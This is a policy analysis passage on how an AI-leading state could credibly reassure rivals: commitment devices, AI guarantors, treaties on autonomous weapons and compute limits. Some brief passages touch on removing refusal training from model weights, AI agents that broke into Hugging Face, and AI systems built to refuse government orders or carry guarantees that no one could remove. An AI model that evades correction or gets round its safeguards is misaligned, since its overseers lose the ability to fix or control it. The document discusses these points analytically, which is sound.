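Tying hands works in the example if the leader would lose at least 60 by breaking the promise. An aggressive leader and a restrained one would both make the promise, so the rival would not learn which it faced, but it would not need to know because neither would attack. A penalty of 60 would also restrain a later government that valued trampling at 60, but not one that valued it at 80. An aggressive leader would reveal itself only in special circumstances. For example, if it expected to lose more than 10 by leaving its advantage unused and the penalty was above 70, it would prefer war to making the promise.

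In practice, the penalty for a broken promise is often an audience cost, the political damage a leader suffers at home or abroad for going back on their word. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which concluded that such costs can make assurances credible, but they doubt the costs would be high enough here. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could do little to punish a country that no longer needed them. People who disapprove of a broken promise in a survey might also be more forgiving if it had just made their country dominant. A bad reputation would still be a penalty, since a dominant United States might prefer to be admired and to prosper peacefully, but probably one much smaller than 60.

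Sunk costs fail for another reason: an aggressive leader would make any payment that a restrained one would. A restrained leader would pay up to 10 to avoid a war that costs it 10. An aggressive leader would pay up to 70, because it would avoid the same war and later gain 60. Instalment costs fail in the same way, because the leader owes them whatever it does.

A reducible cost works like tied hands but does not depend on voters or foreign opinion. If the leader deposits something worth 60 that it can recover only by leaving the rival alone, it no longer gains from aggression. It is hard to find a deposit that will still be worth 60 after the shift in power, and someone able to keep it.

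### Removing the option to attack

The United States could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities, such as designing new weapons, or systems that refuse to use those abilities even when the government orders them to. A rival that was sure of these limits would not need to know what the United States intended.

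Developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse to help design weapons. A rival would also have to confirm that the known American systems were harmless and that no secret ones existed. Hidden data centres would make secret systems hard to rule out, just as they would make a limit on training hard to verify. Even a system that could not design a weapon might make a scientific discovery that engineers then turned into one. It might also help develop a more dangerous successor.

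Developers could address the last problem by having each system refuse to help build a successor without the same guarantee. But developers want to be able to change an AI system's goals if it behaves dangerously, and a guarantee that nobody could remove would prevent that. It could also make a badly chosen rule permanent.

### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers already publish model specifications, which describe how their systems should behave and could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. The government could keep a public procedure for changing the rules, audit any removal of safeguards and let only a few people use the altered models. Hardware that stopped chips from producing certain capabilities would be harder to evade, but may take several more years to develop.

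Patell and Guest propose similar changes to secret weapons programmes. The US defence secretary can currently restrict information about some of them to a few members of Congress and their staff. Ending this practice for weapons developed with AI would make it harder to prepare an attack without objections. Announcing the change could backfire, though, by suggesting that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

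Congress could also demand a larger role in decisions to use force. The constitution gives it the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered attacks without its approval, including the bombing of Iran in 2025. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required consultation before a "significant armed conflict", defined as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. But software could disable a country's defences in minutes without soldiers taking part. A new law would have to cover such attacks, as well as covert operations, which presidents can sometimes delay reporting to Congress.

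Rivals may not distinguish a leading power's companies from the state. Chinese military researchers repeatedly saw the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A promise that covered only Pentagon-owned systems would therefore leave out much of what China feared.

A president could reverse many of these measures, and Chinese officials could not check whether American agencies followed classified rules. But the measures would not have to convince Beijing completely. In the example, the rival would no longer have a reason to attack if the measures lowered its estimate of p from 15 to 8 per cent.

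### Deposits, locked weapons and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest discuss three stronger devices, which they regard as speculative and far outside normal policy. In an escrow arrangement, the United States would place valuable assets with a third party and lose them if it seriously harmed a rival. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked a rival.

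The deposit could stay there indefinitely, so an aggressive government could not wait for its return. But AI might make today's chips nearly worthless. A dominant United States might also recover them by force, although it would then have to strike the host and the rival together, which is harder than striking the rival alone. Patell and Guest consider depositing historical artefacts, because AI would not make them more plentiful, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to avoid losing them.

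An active shield is a weapon that works only in defence. In one version, it could not fire until its sensors detected an attack. Americans might try to fake an attack to unlock it, while a rival might try to hide a real one. During negotiations, each government would favour triggers that it secretly knew how to fool. A lock that disabled a missile over another country's territory would be simpler, since it would depend only on the missile's location. Nuclear weapons already have locks that stop officers from using them without authorisation, but an active shield would have to restrain the government itself. The shield would reassure nobody if the United States kept enough ordinary weapons to attack without it.

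Automatic degradation would punish an attack instead of preventing it. For example, a mechanism might cut power to important military data centres if it detected an American first strike. But a false alarm could then disarm the United States, and a rival would have reason to cause one.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent in the UN resolution that endorsed Iran's 2015 nuclear deal. Any participant in the deal could report a serious breach, and sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so nobody could veto the penalty. Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned the following month, but Russia and China refused to recognise them. Governments still have to carry out an automatic legal penalty. A switch in a data centre would work without them, but it would have to be protected from its owner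 for as long as the promise lasted.

### Sharing the gains

A leading state could also give its rivals a reason to welcome its success. If peace gave the rival in the example benefits worth 10, which the rival would lose if the leader trampled it, the limit on p would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18. Patell and Guest make a related point about diplomacy. If the United States used AI to eradicate diseases, for instance, other countries would gain too, which could offset some of their fear.

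The rival would have to believe that the benefits would continue. Suppose the United States gave a Chinese public fund shares in American AI companies. Washington could later freeze them, as Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. It could also cut off access to an AI service that ran on American computers. If China had its own copy of the AI model, it could keep using it, but the model might help its armed forces as well as its hospitals. So the benefits that are hardest to take back can also be the most dangerous to give. Treatments and vaccines may be the best exception, since most add little to military power and their makers can publish the formulas.

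President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme is a precedent. In December 1953 he proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium to an international agency for peaceful use. That agency, the IAEA, was established in 1957, but the United States supplied much of the help directly, including research reactors, fuel and training. Countries that took the help often had to accept safeguards, and the NPT later made a similar exchange the basis of a nearly worldwide agreement.

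The same assistance also spread the means to make weapons. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States provided heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India made plutonium in the reactor and used it in its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. A type shift can also happen in the state that receives help, as well as in the one that gives it. The United States gave Iran a research reactor in 1967, 12 years before a revolution brought a hostile government to power.

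Atoms for Peace is weaker evidence that shared benefits can reassure a leading state's main rival. Most of the help went to allies and to countries the United States hoped to influence, while the Soviet Union ran a competing programme. A comparable offer on AI might win support from smaller countries without easing China's fears.

### AI as the guarantor

AI might instead supply the missing commitment. The research agenda *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton 2020) describes games in which players delegate their decisions to programs that can read each other's code. In the earlier example of an agreement, each state gets 3 if both comply and 1 if both cheat, while a state that cheats alone gets 5. Each state could submit a program that complies if the other program is identical and cheats if it is not. Both would then comply and get 3. A state that submitted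 any other program would face a cheating opponent and get at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch, even if they play only once.

In principle, this solves a problem that promises and reputations cannot, because the other side can see how the program will behave before deciding what to do. Requiring identical code is impractical, though, and Clifton lists more general methods among the open questions. He also asks how anyone would know that the program controlled what its owner did. In his example, two robots have to press buttons. Each can read the other's program but can't be sure that the program will determine which button the other robot presses. Similarly, a government could show inspectors a peaceful program and send its orders through another.

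Present AI systems are even harder to inspect, because their behaviour emerges from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Reading a model's parameters, or weights, does not reliably show what it will do. OpenAI had complete access to the agents that broke into Hugging Face but did not foresee the attack. An owner can also retrain or replace a system after an inspection. Patell and Guest note that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove some of the training that makes it refuse requests.

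A more ambitious idea is to let AI systems bargain for states and enforce the result. Rival governments could jointly train a new system, inspect it together and give it control of enough weapons to punish a breach. They would need only enough confidence in it to prefer the settlement to war or to falling hopelessly behind. If none of them could later take back control, a shift in power would no longer make their promises worthless.

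But this would also make mistakes permanent. A hidden flaw in the system, or sabotage by one side during training, could leave both governments defenceless. Leaders might agree on terms that protected their own power at their citizens' expense. Because any settlement would reflect each state's strength when the talks began, both would have a reason to race beforehand. A sufficiently trustworthy system might also come too late, after the shift in power that made it necessary.

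Better commitment would also make threats more effective. Clifton compares the danger to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at once, they crash. In his example, a driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, the one who swerves loses 1, and both lose 10 in a crash. If neither can predict the other, the game has an equilibrium in which each goes straight one time in ten, so they crash one time in 100. Governments with reliable commitment devices might similarly hurry to make demands they could not withdraw.

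Clifton suggests that each side could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other refused a fair division. This fails if they disagree about what is fair, although they could commit to a longer bargaining procedure. Transparency might help a government notice a dangerous commitment in time, but it would also encourage such commitments, because a threat works only if the other side can see it. Patell and Guest worry that if the United States became able to bind itself on demand, rivals might press for promises that went well beyond respect for their survival.

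National laws offer a partial model for allowing binding promises without also allowing binding threats. Courts enforce contracts, but as Clifton points out, they do not normally let a blackmailer arrange to go to prison if he fails to carry out his threat. Governments that used AI to build commitment devices would have to agree on a similar restriction, and each would be tempted to keep a device for threats in reserve.

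## International bodies for AI: decision rules, membership and enforcement

A ban on commitment devices for threats, like any other common rule on AI, would need someone to interpret it and respond when a government broke it. No court above states can do this, so states would have to create a body and agree on how it decides, who belongs to it, what it does and how members can leave. A conference on autonomous weapons in November 2026 showed that much can depend on the decision rule alone.

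### Consensus among 128 states

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), in force since 1983, restricts weapons that harm civilians indiscriminately or injure soldiers more than necessary. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines these as systems that rely on sensor data instead of human input to select and attack targets. Some weapons already come close to meeting this definition. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war in Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres of an attack.

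New rules had broad support. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations, A News reports. Mother Jones counted nearly 100 countries in Geneva that wanted binding rules quickly. *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting negotiations.

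Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept out observers, including the European Union, so the talks had to continue informally. The United States then proposed discussing optional guidelines for five more years. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules, while France wanted a mixture of binding and non-binding ones. *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* (Antena 3, 2026) reports that China and Iran were open to a new protocol. If China expected Russia to block a protocol, it could take this position with little risk of being bound by one.

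*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed between drafts. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. During the last night, its supporters settled for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft at about 2:00 on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words, and they were gone by 3:30.

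The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". A group of government experts has until 2028 to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. But under the consensus rule, either Russia or the United States can still veto one in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat said afterwards that countries that wanted a treaty gave way because they feared leaving with nothing.

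Because any of the 128 members can block a proposal, even rare objections stop most of them. If each member independently had a 1 per cent chance of objecting, a proposal would pass only 28 per cent of the time. In practice, objections come mostly from the states that a rule would constrain most, so any rule that passes has their consent. In 1995 CCW members banned lasers designed to blind soldiers, and the United States, Russia and China all joined the ban. But those lasers mattered far less to their armies than autonomous weapons do.

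### Treaties without the strongest states

A majority can also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW. In May 1996 CCW members agreed on only modest limits on landmines. That October Canada invited governments that wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines to negotiate one separately, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty 14 months later. RBC-Ukraine reports that Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch gave a similar timetable in Geneva, saying that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months. Infobae's *El CICR reclama un tratado internacional sobre armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross also cited the bans on landmines and cluster munitions as precedents.

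Members of the landmine convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. The United States has hardly used such mines itself since 1991, though, so the ban may have influenced outsiders too. Russia has laid mines across large areas of Ukraine. In 2025, five of its neighbours (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice that they were leaving the convention because they no longer wanted to do without a weapon that Russia would use against them.

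Great powers are especially unlikely to join treaties that ban weapons they rely on. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that 95 states have signed the treaty banning nuclear weapons and that none of them has any. A treaty on autonomous weapons without Russia and the United States could restrain smaller armies and make exporting them less respectable, but it would not stop either power from using such weapons against the other.

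Some bodies let a majority bind all members. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, two-thirds of the members can speed up the cuts for all if they include most of the rich countries and most of the poor ones. The IAEA's board of 35 governments usually decides by simple majority. In June 2025 it voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its obligations. But the board can only refer a violator to the Security Council, where a permanent member can veto penalties.

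### Universal membership, a club or a US–China core

How many states an agreement needs depends on how soon outsiders could catch up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next competitor would probably need a couple of years if China paused too. The United States and China could therefore begin without the rest of the world, but other states would need to join before long.

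China says it prefers a body open to all. In 2023 it opposed "exclusive groups" that keep other countries from developing AI, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Universal membership gives smaller states a say in decisions about a technology that could harm them, but it also lets many governments with no frontier AI delay those decisions.

A club of countries that already trust one another can move faster. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union, but not China, formed a network of public institutes that test advanced AI. A club that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also control most of the supply of advanced chips. But China would probably see it as another American alliance, and limits that bound only the members would not address the most dangerous rivalry, which is between the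 United States and China.

Scher and his co-authors, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, propose that the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. A council of two can meet and change a limit within a day, but it too works by consensus, since either member can block a decision. Other countries would have to follow rules that two rivals had made. Cameron argues that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance, which would give those countries a reason to stay out.

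### Shared science, inspection and joint development

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023), an early paper on the subject, describes four possible institutions. One would assess the science, a second would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would spread access to AI, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety. Governments have made the most progress with scientific assessment, which requires the least of them.

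In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is to summarise research each year for the Dialogue, where governments, companies and researchers exchange views. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make rules, and their remit excludes military AI. The panel may help governments agree on how dangerous a civilian system is, but it cannot correct military commanders' mistaken beliefs about a rival's weapons.

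OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. Such an agency could act as a neutral inspector and report only whether each side was complying. But the IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian plants to open. An agency for frontier AI would have to begin with the United States and China, the states best able to refuse. It would also need something to offer them, perhaps access to computing power or tested models, as the IAEA's founders offered help with nuclear energy.

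A joint laboratory would go further by replacing the race with a single project. The usual model is CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that 12 European states founded in 1954. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, compared planned public support for very large European AI data centres to CERN. CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires it to publish its results. A laboratory that built the world's most capable AI could not safely publish everything, and every member would gain staff who knew its secrets. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a uranium-enrichment venture owned by Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. He took Urenco's centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, which used them in its nuclear weapons programme.

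The members would also have to decide who controlled the result. MacAskill and Hadshar (2025) point to Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964 that gave votes in proportion to investment. The United States began with about 61 per cent of the votes. Its allies accepted this because they wanted satellites they could not yet launch themselves. China can build advanced AI on its own, so it would be much less likely to accept a minority share.

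### Punishment for violations

The United States proposed a much stronger body for nuclear technology in June 1946, when it alone had the bomb. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949.

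Each government asked the other to take the first risk, and neither could rely on what the other would do afterwards. Historians disagree about whether Stalin, whose scientists were already working on a bomb, would have accepted any version. The dispute over the veto may have mattered less than it seemed. Dean Acheson, who had led work on an earlier draft, thought only war could punish a great power, whatever the voting rule. His draft relied on warning instead. If a state seized the authority's plants on its territory, the others would see its intentions and have time to respond before it had many bombs.

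Trade penalties can work against states that are less powerful or care less about the issue. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. Suppose a country saves 4 by staying outside an agreement but loses 10 times the members' share of its trade. If members account for 30 per cent of that trade, the country loses 3 and stays out. At 50 per cent it loses 5 and joins, which increases what the next country would lose by staying out. The protocol therefore took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. A fund also helped poorer members pay for substitutes, and every country eventually joined. Chemical companies could sell those substitutes at a profit, but frontier AI has no comparable substitute.

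Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a similar penalty for AI. An international organisation would certify countries that enforced its standards, and members would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. Members could also withhold chips from those countries, a penalty that would hurt more and be easier to target.

China objects to this use of chips because it is already a target of American chip restrictions. It challenged those restrictions at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and in 2025 it tightened controls on its own exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. In July 2025, after American legislators proposed that exported chips should report their location, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained backdoors. Beijing could see a device that Washington uses to check compliance as a means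 of sabotage. China might accept a chip penalty if both governments had to approve its use, but it could then block any use against itself.

### A draft agreement to stop short of superintelligence

The MIRI draft shows what a body would need if its members wanted to halt AI development for decades. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ban would cover a new model trained with as much computation as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models. The coalition would locate the world's AI chips and allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored sites.

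At the rate assumed earlier for an H100, 16 of them would pass the lower threshold in 18 days but would need about five years to reach the upper one. But Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes five years of computing on those chips would take about ten weeks three years from now. The draft therefore also bans research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

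Enforcement would begin with export controls and diplomatic pressure, then move to sanctions. If these failed, countries could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt a project. The main text does not specify how far they could go, but the phrase would cover both sabotage and air strikes. Such threats might stop a small country, but against a nuclear power they would carry the same risks as the sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues propose. If the violator were the United States or China, the Executive Council could not act without the violator's agreement, so the other country's main threat would be to restart its own programme.

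Some critics find the draft too strict and would rather build defences, or pause briefly while AI helps with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers might have dangerous AI before defenders had fixed their systems, and that nobody could yet trust early AI systems to solve the safety problem. Other critics find the draft too lenient because the chips would still exist, so a member that broke out of the agreement could move quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories might delay such a member by a decade or more, but the draft keeps them so that people don't lose the AI services they already use.

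Much of Scher and colleagues' case for an international AI agreement rests on the claim that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is enough to justify it. A government that believed that figure might agree, but one that put the risk at 0.1 per cent could reasonably prefer new medicines and faster growth, and might expect the agreement's ban on research to do more harm than the AI systems it prevented. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign. They suggest starting with confidence-building and transparency measures, which governments could accept without agreeing on the size of the risk.

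### Leaving, and the chips left over

Governments rarely give up the right to leave a treaty. In the eight treaty cases that Finke examined, most treaties say how a dissatisfied member can leave, but none states the conditions under which its purpose would be complete. The table gives the notice of withdrawal required by several of these treaties and by the landmine convention.

| Agreement | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
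|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 2 years | Japan |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | United States |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea (disputed) |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | 1 year, after an initial 3 years | United States, twice |
| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | 1 year, longer during a war | Nobody |
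| Landmine convention | 6 months, longer during a war | Five neighbours of Russia |

A notice period for withdrawal gives the other members time to respond or to persuade the departing state to stay. North Korea suspended its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, one day before it would have taken effect. Ten years later, it claimed that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Under some treaties, a state that is already at war when its notice expires remains bound until the conflict ends. This prevents a government from leaving just as the rules begin to matter, but it may also lead a government that expects war to leave before one starts.

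Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering rogue AI, misuse and damage to society. If the members could not agree on conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. A member could leave after four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because that was the shortest time in which anyone had built a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider started to build one. But a member that had kept its old data centres would not need to build one.

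The MIRI draft would lift restrictions only after conditions such as years of proven success in making AI safe, an expert consensus on the methods and the creation of a jointly monitored project were met. Each condition could give someone a veto over lifting the restrictions. For example, a country whose participation was necessary for the joint project could keep them in force by staying out. Finke also considers using a lack of harmful AI incidents as evidence of safety, but opponents of AI could cause incidents on purpose, and the absence of accidents with weak models is little evidence that stronger ones are safe.

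Chips bought during the agreement could also make it dangerous for the limit to expire. Finke warns that developers who expect a limit to expire will prepare for that day. Suppose the limit equals the largest training run possible when it began, and that available computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumed. After five years, developers could do 1,024 times as much computing in the same time. If the limit then disappeared, they could use all of it at once, and the state with the most chips might gain very quickly. Such a sudden shift in power can give a rival a reason for preventive war.

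Members could avoid the jump by raising the limit in steps. If they raised it tenfold each year while computing power kept doubling every six months, the limit would catch up with it after about seven and a half years. They could also restrict chip production from the start, though companies would then have fewer chips for the services the agreement allowed. Without either measure, a government that feared the expiry date would have reason to buy as many chips as possible, and so would its rival.

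### The case against a global body

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation that would control and stifle superintelligence, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. He said he would not allow such regulation. He also called the technology almost entirely positive but said its risks needed care. The country with the most advanced AI would have the most to lose under a common limit, and in a body with one vote per state it could be outvoted by governments that would give up little. Trump's position leaves room for agreements with China alone, since he discussed human control of military AI with Xi at the same summit.

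A body strong enough to enforce a limit might also become dangerous. It would know where the world's chips were and could decide who used them. Officials could favour their own countries, and a government that captured the body could suppress its competitors. Scher and colleagues accept that authoritarian rulers could misuse chip tracking and the monitoring of researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is likely soon and that its makers could control it. If it is far off, people would live under monitoring for decades to avoid a danger that was not close. Dividing authority among several bodies, publishing their decisions and letting courts review searches would reduce the risk of abuse but make enforcement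 slower.

International bodies are often slow. The IAEA began work more than three years after President Eisenhower proposed it, and the talks on autonomous weapons have lasted over a decade. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. But the landmine ban took only 14 months to negotiate, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years after a general treaty on the ozone layer. Speed depends largely on whether governments want a result and whether an opponent can stop them. Once members of the Montreal Protocol vote to speed up cuts in a chemical it already controls, the decision normally binds them all after six months without further ratification. A compute limit could work the same way, but the United States and China would each have to accept that other countries might outvote them on their own AI programmes.
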